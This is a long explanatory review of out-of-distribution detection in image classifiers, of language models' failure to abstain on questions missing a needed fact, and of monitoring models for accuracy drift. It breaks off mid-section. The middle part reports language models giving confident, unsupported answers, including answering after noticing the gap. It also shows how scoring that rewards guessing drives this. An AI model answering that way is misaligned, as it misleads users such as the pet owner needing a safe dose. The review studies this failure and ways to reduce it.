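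In one simple demonstration, researchers trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of new pictures of these three correctly. When they showed it dogs, the features it extracted overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Features such as fur and legs would be enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network did not need to learn how a cat differs from a dog.

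To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the labelled features of both familiar and OOD images, then sorts new images from the same two sources. A real detector has no such examples. They tested the oracle on four networks trained on ImageNet, using three collections of OOD images. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not separate the two sources cleanly. If its AUROC were 0.93, they would count the remaining 0.07 as an error that no detector using those features could remove. This is a reasonable estimate, though a little too strict, because a more flexible classifier might find a curved boundary that a linear one misses.

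Detectors also make errors when they give weight to features that do not help. A network may compute hundreds of features, but only a few may distinguish the known classes from a particular set of OOD inputs, and random variation in the rest can hide the difference. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to familiar and OOD features together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. In two of the four networks, it closed almost the whole gap to the oracle.

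The improvement depends on knowing the OOD images in advance. In one network, 32 directions chosen using ImageNet-OOD, a collection of objects outside the 1,000 classes, improved the detection of those objects but made the detector significantly worse at spotting textures and the plants of iNaturalist. An unknown object may differ from the known ones in shape, while an image of striped cloth differs because it contains no object. A developer who does not know which kinds of OOD images the system will encounter cannot tell which directions to keep.

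Confidence scores can be low on familiar kinds of images and high on unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a model has low confidence in any one label, even though the photographs come from the same source as its training data. Confidence scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were about as confident on pictures of striped textures as on familiar images, and detection was close to chance. Across 14 models and three OOD collections, the softmax score missed 66.5% of OOD images on average.

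Ensembles are also an imperfect way to detect unfamiliar inputs, because they measure disagreement between networks. That disagreement tends to shrink as the training data grow, but collecting more pictures of familiar inputs does not make unfamiliar ones rarer. In an experiment with a related method, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as they added training data.

A generative model seems more promising, because it estimates how common an input is in the training data. But the probability that an input came from elsewhere depends on a ratio:

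p(x | outside) / p(x | familiar)

A generative model trained on familiar data estimates how likely a value is in that data, but not how likely it is in outside data. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement that averages 0 in familiar data and 2 in outside data, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A model that fits the familiar data perfectly scores values as unusual if they are far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Treating higher values as more suspicious gives 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing that values in the outside data tend to be higher.

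The mismatch can be large. Suppose a collection is half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 equally common dog breeds and 10 equally common cat breeds. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a generative model that tracks breeds would rate a typical dog as far more unusual than a typical cat, although both are familiar. Li and colleagues also tested a modern image generator trained on ImageNet. It was fairly good at detecting that iNaturalist images were unlike its training data but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

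### Is the model's likely error a better target?

One reply to Li and colleagues is that users care much more about whether an answer is wrong than about where the input came from. In the new scanner example, a detector of likely errors would ideally flag 50 images instead of 1,000. A photograph of several objects may also deserve a flag if the model cannot determine which one the user means, even though the photograph resembles the training data. On this view, a confidence score that flags it is working correctly.

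A model can still be accurate on inputs that it fails to flag as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues tested a version of the language model BART trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When confidence scores were used to flag sentence pairs from a different collection, based on image captions, they missed at least 95% of them, no better than random flagging. But that collection uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model could still have judged most of the pairs correctly. The test measured only whether the scores identified pairs from outside the training data. Li and colleagues say that many users would rather have a model that handles noisy images or another hospital's scans well than one that only flags them.

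When an input belongs to a class that was absent from the training data, every answer the model can give is wrong, so a detector should flag the input whether it is meant to find unfamiliar inputs or likely errors. Confidence scores can fail to do this. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, and it labelled clear pictures of dogs as trucks with the same confidence it had in real trucks, so a confidence score could not flag the dogs. Developers who expect both new classes and changes in how familiar classes look need to test for both.

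### Larger models and knowledge of what to expect

Larger models trained on more varied data learn more features, so they may already have features that distinguish dogs from cats even if a particular task does not require them. Li and colleagues agree that this helps, but with the largest model they tested, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5%, and the best ordinary detector did considerably worse. Some models also improved sharply because their earlier training had included the larger image collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes. This helps in practice if the earlier training covers what the system will encounter, but testing a model on images from a collection it was trained on does not show how well it detects inputs that are new to it.

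Models that connect images with text allow another approach, because developers can describe possible outsiders in words. The software compares an image with the names of the known classes and with a list of outside names:

familiarity = similarity to known names / (similarity to known names + similarity to outside names)

If "cat" and "dog" are the known names and "fox" is on the outside list, a picture of a fox should get a low score. Choosing the right names for the outside list is difficult. *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends the list while the system is in use, starting with 2,000 words far from the known classes. When an image gets a low score, the software derives a text-like description from it and adds this to the list used to judge later images. It also keeps each new description away from the known classes, because an odd picture of a dog could otherwise make the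 system treat later dogs as outsiders.

On OpenOOD's ImageNet test, TINS has an AUROC of 0.827 for near out-of-distribution (OOD) images and 0.969 for far ones, compared with 0.752 and 0.949 for an earlier method with a fixed list. It still misses 58% of near-OOD images and 13% of far-OOD images. SCALE, which uses an ordinary classifier and no text, is only slightly behind on AUROC, at 0.814 and 0.965. TINS also offers less protection against the first OOD image it receives, because it can learn from such images only after processing some.

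Rozumnyi and colleagues measured how much the right list would help. The best of the eight image–text models they tested missed 69% of their 655 images when it used a list of general dictionary words. The miss rate fell to 51% when a language model generated 20 close relatives of each known class, and to 6% when the researchers supplied the true names of the outside classes.

This counters part of Li and colleagues' argument, because the large model's features contained most of the information needed to recognise inputs unlike the training data. But it supports another part, because the software could use that information well only when someone specified what to look for. Balachandran found a similar gap in 19 tests on images, documents and text. A classifier given labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs could distinguish them using the network's responses, with an AUROC of 0.87–1.00.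 No detector without such examples matched this classifier, although the gap was small in some tests.

Developers often know something about the inputs that will differ from their training data. For example, developers of a lung cancer model can expect it to receive slides of normal tissue and can collect some. Li and colleagues accept that an "anything else" class can work if its examples represent the unfamiliar inputs the system will receive, but they consider this unrealistic in cases such as driving, where those inputs keep changing.

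### What can be learned without outside examples

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that, without restrictions on the data, no algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from familiar examples alone, because familiar and outside inputs can overlap. Here, learning means getting as close as desired to the best achievable error rate as the number of training examples grows, whichever of the permitted kinds of outside data turns up.

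If a measurement averages 0 in the training data, the best rule for detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on their average. The best detector flags high values if they average 2 and low values if they average −2. The training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from them which rule to use.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be impossible to learn even if familiar and outside inputs never overlap, and even if the required number of examples may vary from case to case. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its points, and outside inputs could lie in those gaps, arbitrarily close to familiar ones.

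Detection becomes learnable if a gap of more than some fixed distance τ separates familiar inputs from outside ones. Any input within τ of a training example must then be familiar, so a nearest-neighbour detector can accept those inputs and flag the rest. This detector flags every outside input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the familiar region. If that region also has a known maximum size, developers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri obtained similar positive results without a fixed gap for data that are spread smoothly enough.

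These conditions fit inputs far from the training data better than inputs close to it. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both label and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. In the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs and cats overlap, so there is no gap for a feature-based detector to use, even though the photographs differ. Where a gap exists, the theorem assumes a width τ that developers cannot measure from familiar examples alone.

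## Detecting missing information in questions put to language models

A pet owner asks a language model how much prednisone to give a dog whose vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but forgets to mention the dog's weight. In a database form, a simple rule could detect the empty weight field. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this question to show why language models face a harder problem. Nothing in the question marks the weight as missing, so the model has to work out which facts the answer requires and then check whether the question includes them.

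### One question with and without a premise

Suppose a payphone costs $0.25 a minute for the first 16 minutes and $0.20 a minute after that. A 36-minute call then costs:

16 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.20 = 4 + 4 = $8

If the first rate is removed, the only price information left is that the rate drops to $0.20 a minute after 16 minutes. The cost in dollars is then 16r + 4, where r is the missing rate. That is $8 if r is $0.25 and $12 if r is $0.50, and nothing in the question favors either. Li and Gu (2026) use this pair of questions in their experiments in *AbstentionOPSD*. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) formally define a question as answerable if the information provided supports exactly one answer.

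The shortened question is still grammatical and looks like thousands of solvable ones. A model can assume a typical rate, do the arithmetic correctly and output a precise price. Its confidence may be high throughout, because each step is easy once it has made the assumption.

### How often models abstain

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions, some answerable and some not. The unanswerable ones cover six scenarios:

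- Answer unknown: nobody has the answer, as with next year's election result.
- False premise: the question assumes something untrue.
- Stale: the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- Subjective: the answer depends on personal views.
- Underspecified context: the problem lacks a necessary fact, such as the payphone's first rate.
- Underspecified intent: the user's meaning is unclear, as in a request for directions to "Springfield".

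A model abstains if it says that information is missing, expresses uncertainty or asks for clarification. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and versions of Llama 3.1 with up to 405 billion parameters. Results ranged from nearly perfect abstention on one set of unknowable questions to almost none on MediQ, a set of medical questions with incomplete patient information. Larger Llama models performed barely better than smaller ones.

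Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often train them by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on mathematics and science. Giving one of them a longer reasoning budget improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Results for o1, another reasoning model, were mixed.

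Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested six model families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, and again found that reasoning versions were worse than ordinary versions at abstaining, relative to answering. Gu and colleagues report that what they call frontier models abstained on 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. The lower figure is also their result for a small 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so it is a poor guide to the strongest systems.

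Results for larger commercial models depend heavily on the task. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 abstained on only 5.1% of questions from FaithEval, a test with unanswerable and misleading passages, and on 38.7% when a prompt encouraged abstention. The newer GPT-6 Astra often answered wrongly in Wu and Xiao's test of contracts with missing definitions. These tests used different questions and instructions, so their results do not show a trend.

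### Why scoring rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, the expected scores are:

guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

Guessing is therefore the better choice whenever it has any chance of success. Suppose two models each know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 300 and scores 700. The second guesses on those 300 and gets 20% of them right, so it scores 760 and ranks higher despite giving 240 wrong answers.

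A penalty of c points for each wrong answer changes the calculation. Guessing then pays only if:

p > c / (1 + c)

The model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, or more than 75% sure if the penalty is 3 points. This is the same trade-off as in Chow's rule.

The problem carries over to training when developers use such scores as rewards. If every training question has a checkable answer, "I don't know" never earns a reward. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the damage reasoning training does to abstention. They tested Tülu 3, whose developers published a version from each stage of training, and found that the model abstained less after the stage that rewarded checkable answers. That timing supports the explanation but does not prove it.

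Penalizing wrong answers may not be enough on its own to make a model abstain when a question is missing a premise. A model that assumes the usual payphone rate may be 95% confident in $8, so even a heavy penalty would not stop it from answering. Developers also need questions for which the correct response is to abstain.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model may fail on the payphone question because it overlooks the missing rate, or because it mentions the problem in its reasoning and then assumes a rate anyway. Gu and colleagues call the second failure the detection-to-abstention gap. To measure it, they gave a second language model the question and the first model's response, and asked whether the response had detected the missing conditions. A separate check classified the final answer as an abstention or not. This gives three rates:

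detection rate = questions where the response mentions the gap / questions with a gap

abstention rate = questions where the model abstains / questions with a gap

abstention after detection = abstention rate / detection rate

The last formula assumes that a model abstains only after detecting the gap. Annotators checked 200 abstentions and found that all mentioned the missing condition.

The researchers used mathematics problems with missing premises and four parts of AbstentionBench. A 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 detected the missing information in 52.9% of the questions but abstained on only 21.1%. On 31.8% of the questions, it mentioned the gap but answered anyway.

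Plain reinforcement learning, with a reward for abstaining on questions with missing information, raised Qwen3's abstention rate to 63.6%. Gu and colleagues give its detection rate as 77.8% in their discussion but 69.4% in their results tables. The detection rate is therefore either 14 or 6 percentage points higher than the abstention rate, and in most of its failures the model now doesn't detect that information is missing.

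Li and Gu used a stricter check, in which the judge read the question and the reasoning but not the final answer. A smaller Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters explicitly identified the problem in 316 of 404 unanswerable questions. It still gave an unsupported answer in 135 of those 316 cases (42.7%).

Models' internal signals also contain information about whether a question can be answered. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to tell answerable from unanswerable mathematics problems using a model's internal numbers. By the end of the reasoning, most probes were right more than 80% of the time. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when choosing an answer. The researchers also took cases where a model had reasoned in circles until it ran out of space, interrupted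 the reasoning at several points, and asked for an answer. In more than half of these cases, the model could correctly abstain at one or more of those points.

All of these studies use language models as judges. When Gu and colleagues checked their judge against human annotators, it was right about detection in 95.7% of 300 responses and about abstention in 96.3% of another 300. The AbstentionBench judge was less accurate, at 88%. Gu and colleagues' abstention judge is given a label saying whether the model should abstain, which could influence its judgment in borderline cases. Judges have access only to the model's written output, so if missing information affects the model's computation but doesn't show up in its text, it is counted as undetected.

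### Judging before solving

Gu and colleagues' remedy, judge-then-solve, requires the model to decide whether a question is answerable before solving it. The model lists what the question provides, checks whether anything necessary is missing, and writes "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and explain what is missing. For the payphone question, it would list the later rate and the length of the call, note that the first rate is missing, and decline to answer.

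Training has two stages. The model first imitates 1,091 example responses in this format, which GPT-5.2 wrote. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes eight responses to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward is a sum of four terms:

reward = format + consistency + task + length

The format term is 1 if the response follows the required structure. The consistency term is 1 if the final response matches the judgement, so a model that writes "unanswerable" and then gives a price loses this point. The task term depends on whether the model should have answered, and applies only if the response has earned the first two points. For responses that have, the totals before the length term are:

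| Question | Final response | Task term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a fact | Abstains | 1 | 3 |
| Missing a fact | Answers | 0 | 2 |
| Complete | Correct answer | 1 | 3 |
| Complete | Wrong answer | 0 | 2 |
| Complete | Abstains | −1 | 1 |

The length term adds or subtracts at most 0.1 and applies only to failures. It favours shorter responses when the model gives an unsupported answer to an incomplete question, to discourage long reasoning after the model has found a gap. When the model fails on a complete question, the term favours longer responses.

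On complete questions, this reward still encourages guessing, because a wrong answer earns 2 points and an abstention only 1. The model learns to abstain when a fact is absent from the question, but not when the question is too hard for it. It also needs fairly strong evidence of a gap. Suppose it would solve a question 90% of the time if the question were complete, and let u be the probability that a fact is missing. The expected task rewards are:

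answer: 0.9 × (1 − u)

abstain: u − (1 − u) = 2u − 1

Abstaining has the higher expected reward only if u is above about 66%.

The table shows the results on questions with missing information.

| Model and method | Detection | Abstention | Abstention after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek 14B, plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% |
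| DeepSeek 14B, judge-then-solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3 30B, judge-then-solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% |

The near-perfect figures in the last column partly reflect the format, which forces the model to stop once it has judged a question unanswerable. Qwen3 still missed about 27% of the gaps, and it gained little from the judgement step. With judge-then-solve, it abstained on 72.4% of incomplete questions and needlessly withheld answers to 5.3% of complete ones, compared with 69.2% and 1.6% for a version with similar training but no judgement step. The researchers trained each version only once, so the three-point difference in abstention may be chance. The judgement step raised DeepSeek's abstention much more, from 61.1% to 88.5%.

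Accuracy on complete questions may have fallen more than reported. Qwen3's reported rate of correct answers fell from 97.5% to 93.4%, but this rate seems to count only the questions it answered. One intermediate version has a correct rate higher than the share of questions it answered, which would be impossible if the rate covered all questions. If the rates do count only answered questions, the share of all complete questions that Qwen3 answered correctly fell from 97.5% to about 88%, and DeepSeek's fell from 92% to about 80%.

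Whether judge-then-solve is worthwhile depends on how common incomplete questions are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions lack a necessary fact. The original Qwen3 would give about 79 unsupported answers to those questions and 22 wrong answers to the complete ones, or 101 bad answers in total. With judge-then-solve, it would give about 28 unsupported answers and 56 wrong ones, or 84 in total, but also about 80 fewer correct answers. If half of the questions were incomplete, judge-then-solve would reduce bad answers much more, from about 407 to 169.

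### Stopping the reasoning early

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, and much of the rest may have been redundant. They compared this with the behaviour of 83 people, who spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. All the reasoning models abstained less accurately than these people did. (The participants had seen examples of both kinds of question and chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", so they knew to look for gaps. The models' prompt also warned that information might be missing.)

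The researchers then trained four small models with a reward that penalises reasoning after the gap first appears:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Here accuracy is 1 or 0, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the number of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that first mentions the gap in sentence 10 and abstains after sentence 40 gets a reward of 0.625, or 0.92 if it abstains after sentence 12. A model could also raise its reward by not mentioning the gap until the last sentence, but the researchers found that k stayed about the same or fell.

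In the paper's detailed results, abstention rose by an average of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1, though its summary gives 14.7%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03. A simple penalty on all long reasoning reduced accuracy three times as much, probably because it also shortened reasoning that the models needed.

Developers can also stop the reasoning from outside, without retraining the model. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, compiled 102 expressions of uncertainty, such as "impossible to determine", that are typical of reasoning about incomplete questions. Their software checks the text every 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates:

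uncertainty density = uncertainty expressions so far / tokens so far

One version uses conformal prediction to set the threshold from the highest density that the model's reasoning reached on each of a set of solvable questions. If the threshold is 0.012, the software stops a new response that has five such expressions in its first 250 tokens, because its density is 0.02.

The researchers tested the method on 12 models and four sets of mathematics questions, three of which differed from the set used to choose the threshold. The method stopped between 49% and 75% of responses to unanswerable questions, and between 3% and 6% of responses to answerable ones. It did worst on a set with short responses, many of which ended before the first check. It also needs access to the reasoning text and cannot detect a gap that the text never mentions.

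Probes were more sensitive than counts of expressions of uncertainty, but less reliable on new kinds of question. On mathematics questions from a general knowledge test, a probe stopped a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 95% of unanswerable questions but also on 41% of answerable ones. Counting expressions of uncertainty stopped it on 86% and 6% respectively. Liu and colleagues had better results when they used probes to monitor a model and then guided it towards abstention. For a model of the same size, abstention rose from 54% to 78%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 percentage points. However, their main test used problems from the same collection as the probe's training data, so the test questions differed less from those the probe was trained on.

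### Training on a single question

Li and Gu trained models to abstain using only the payphone question with the missing rate. Their method uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, receives an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and otherwise abstain. The other, the student, receives only the question. The student writes 32 responses, and training moves its probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's. The quantity to minimise is the average over all positions in the text of:

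sum over possible tokens v of P_student(v) × log(P_student(v) / P_teacher(v))

For example, suppose that after noting the missing rate, the student has a 70% chance of continuing with an assumption and a 30% chance of abstaining, while the teacher's chances are 20% and 80%. The sum is 0.58, and it would be zero if the two had the same probabilities. The researchers repeated this procedure ten times, without using labels or correct answers.

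The test used 744 questions in mathematics, history and science. After training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained on 85.9% of unanswerable questions, up from 47.8%. Training on the complete payphone question instead did not help a 4-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the improvement came from the missing fact rather than the extra practice. Even training on a request to answer "a general question", with no question attached, worked fairly well.

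The result is less surprising because adding the instruction to each question was enough to raise the 8-billion-parameter model's abstention to 78.7%, and the model did not abstain on any answerable questions. Training made most of this effect permanent and added about seven points, but the model then abstained on 2.6% of answerable questions. With more training, the models also began to abstain on difficult science questions, where a lack of knowledge can look like a missing premise. Instructions are not always so effective, and Xie and colleagues found that two differently worded prompts barely changed most of their results.

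The table compares the cost of these methods. The studies used different mixes of questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Study and model | Abstention on unanswerable questions, before | After | Needless abstention, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-then-solve | Gu and colleagues, Qwen3 30B | 21.1% | 72.4% | 5.3% |
| Instruction only | Li and Gu, Qwen3 8B | 47.8% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
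| Training on one question | Li and Gu, Qwen3 8B | 47.8% | 85.9% | 2.6% |
| Early stopping | Xie and colleagues, 12 models, missing-premise questions | 1.1% | 73.4% | 3.2% |

### Changing the names in the evidence

Some questions come with documents that are supposed to contain the answer. If a user asks who runs a well-known company and the documents discuss only its products, a model may give a possibly outdated name from its training data. Because the training data supplied an answer, the model's reasoning may not mention that the documents lack one.

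Nguyen and colleagues test for this by changing the names. Their software replaces each person, organisation, place and date in the question and documents with an invented one of the same type, and keeps the relations between them intact. It then runs the model on three such altered versions and translates the answers back. If the documents name Jane Smith as chief executive and the software changes this to Elian Voss, a model that relies on the documents should now answer "Elian Voss". If it gives some other name, or a different one each time, the original answer probably came from memory. The score is:

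agreement = altered versions whose translated answer matches the original / 3

The system abstains if agreement is below 0.6, so at least two of the three answers must match.

With this check, GPT-5.1's abstention rate on FaithEval rose from 5.1% to 70.1%. On HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several passages, it abstained on only 0.3% of questions. Another method, which estimates whether the evidence is sufficient, did slightly better on FaithEval, at 70.7%, but abstained on 14.3% of HotpotQA questions. Changing names therefore seems to cause little needless abstention, though it requires three extra model runs per question.

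The method suits questions about named things. The payphone question has no name to change, and a model that always assumes a rate of $0.25 would give the same answer every time. The method would also miss a consistent mistake in reading the documents. For example, a model that assumes the only person in a passage is the chief executive will assume the same about Elian Voss.

### Asking for the missing fact

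Abstaining protects the pet owner from a wrong dose but does not provide the right one. A web search cannot supply the dog's weight, and searching can make models less likely to abstain when they should. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool. With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Questions with missing context were the hardest, and abstention on them fell from 27.7% to 22.0%. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Georgia, search results cannot show whether the user means the country or the US state.

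The user can settle that with one word, so a clarifying question is often the best response. The system has to choose what to ask, and one common approach is to choose the question expected to reduce its uncertainty the most:

value of a question = entropy now − average entropy after the reply

Suppose two illnesses are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 0.693. If either reply to a question about recent travel would make one illness 90% likely, asking it would reduce the entropy by 0.368, to 0.325. If either reply to a question about sleep would make one illness only 60% likely, asking it would reduce the entropy by 0.020. This measure doesn't account for consequences, so the system should also check that the reply could change the treatment and that asking is worth the user's time.

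Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system described in *Science* in October 2026, questions simulated patients and orders tests. It is designed on the assumption that its information is incomplete, so it mainly has to decide what to ask next and when to stop, whereas a chatbot that receives a single message must first recognise that something is missing. Simulated patients may also be easier to question than real ones, who can forget symptoms or misunderstand the question. Success in this setting is therefore only indirect evidence that a model would ask for the dog's weight without a prompt to look for gaps.

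Most of the abstention tests do not measure the quality of clarifying questions. AbstentionBench gives the same credit for "I don't know" as for a request for the exact missing fact. Some scoring rules also discourage useful partial answers. A reply to the payphone question could say that the call costs $4 plus 16 times the first rate, which would let a user who knows the rate finish the calculation. In training, Gu and colleagues used a judge instructed to treat a formula with variables as a failure to abstain.

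## Estimating a fall in accuracy before the right answers are known

Detectors that judge one case at a time can miss a slow decline in a model's accuracy. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which performance fell over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs from several fields.

The most direct way to check a model's accuracy is to compare its answers with what happened, but that information often arrives late. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in clinical use. For one, the true outcome was a transfer to intensive care, which staff recorded within one to three days. For another, it was a confirmed diagnosis, which took two to eight weeks. Some outcomes are never known. For example, a lender doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

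Before the right answers are known, software can test whether the data have changed, or estimate accuracy from the model's own outputs. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after deployment.

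### Testing whether the data have changed

A two-sample drift test compares old cases with new ones and calculates how likely such a large difference would be if both came from the same source. For a single measurement, such as age, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

D = largest value over all x of |share of old cases at or below x − share of new cases at or below x|

Suppose 40% of the old patients were 60 or younger, compared with 30% of the new ones, and the gap is smaller at every other age. Then D is 0.10. With n cases in each sample, the test flags a change at the usual 5% false-alarm rate if D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). That threshold is 0.19 for 100 cases, 0.061 for 1,000 and 0.006 for 100,000. A small clinic with 100 cases in each sample would therefore miss this change, while a large hospital group with 100,000 would get a flag even for a one-percentage-point change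 that hardly matters.

An image has no single measurement to compare, so developers usually compare the network's features for old and new images. They can also train a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier beats guessing on cases it hasn't seen, the two samples differ in some way. Or they can compare the model's predictions on the two samples, which ignores changes that don't affect the output.

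Repeated testing adds false alarms. A 5% test repeated every week for a year has a 93% chance of raising at least one, even if nothing changes. A cumulative sum chart is designed for continuous checking. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used such charts in a simulated deployment of two chest X-ray products at two trusts of the UK's National Health Service (NHS). For each X-ray, their software estimated from the patient's age and sex how likely the product was to report a given finding. It then added a weight to a running total:

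weight = log(chance of this output if the odds have doubled / chance of this output if nothing has changed)

If the expected chance of a finding is 10%, doubling the odds raises it to 18%. Each X-ray with the finding then adds 0.60 to the total, and each one without it subtracts 0.10, though the total never goes below zero. If the odds have doubled, the total rises by about 0.03 per X-ray on average, so it would reach a limit of 3 after roughly 100 X-rays. The researchers used simulations to set their limits so that the chance of a false alarm stayed at about 5%. Most findings stayed stable at the one site with usable data.

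Data can drift clearly without reducing a model's accuracy. The change may affect a column the model barely uses, or bring in more of the cases it handles well. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that drift tests ignore performance and can lead to needless retraining. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (2025), Nguyen, Shui and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. The model's performance hardly fell in later half-year periods, yet standard drift tests raised more alarms than the researchers' method, which measures disagreement between models.

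### Estimating accuracy from confidence scores

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence on the new cases, which is too high if the model is overconfident. A method called difference of confidences can correct for this by measuring the gap between average confidence and accuracy on labelled cases and subtracting it from the estimate.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, which works in three steps:

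1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled cases from the original source.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of those cases with confidence below t equals the error rate.
3. Count the share of new, unlabelled cases with confidence below t. This is the estimated error rate.

In an invented example, a model has ten labelled cases, two of which it gets wrong, and ten new ones. Two of the labelled cases fall below a threshold of 0.75, which matches the 20% error rate.

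| | Confidence scores | Average | Below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.70, 0.62 | 0.87 | 2 of 10 |
| New cases | 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58 | 0.81 | 4 of 10 |

Average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 81% on the new cases. The model was overconfident by seven points on the labelled cases (87% confidence, 80% accuracy), so the corrected estimate is 74%. Thresholded confidence gives 60%. All three estimates use the same confidence scores, and without labels nobody can tell which is closest to the true accuracy.

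The two wrong answers among the labelled cases may not be the two below the threshold. The count would still match if their confidences were 0.95 and 0.62. The method therefore works only if wrong answers above the threshold remain as common as right answers below it in the new data. This is often roughly true. In Garg and colleagues' tests, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

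*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison, also favours thresholds. It tested several estimators on 197 changes in data, most of which were artificial corruptions of everyday photographs and seven of which were collections of skin images from other institutions. It also tested fitting a separate setting for each class, because models trained on few examples of a class tend to be underconfident about it and overconfident about common classes. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

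| Method | One setting for all classes | One setting per class |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence after temperature scaling | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| Thresholded confidence | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Temperature scaling, then thresholded confidence | 4.5 | 2.9 |

With an average error of three points, the estimates can reveal a collapse in accuracy, but not a fall from 92% to 90%. They were much worse when the mix of classes changed sharply. On photographs from only the two rarest classes, they were off by 27.0 points with one setting for all classes and by 21.7 with a separate setting for each class. Even with separate settings, estimates of sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model catches, were off by 15.0 points on average, so they would be of little use to a hospital that wants to know how many cancers its model misses.

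### Disagreement between models

The models in an ensemble often disagree more on cases they get wrong, so their disagreement can also reveal a decline across many cases. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues built a monitor on this, called D3M. They train a network whose last layer describes a range of plausible models instead of a single one. The monitor then works as follows:

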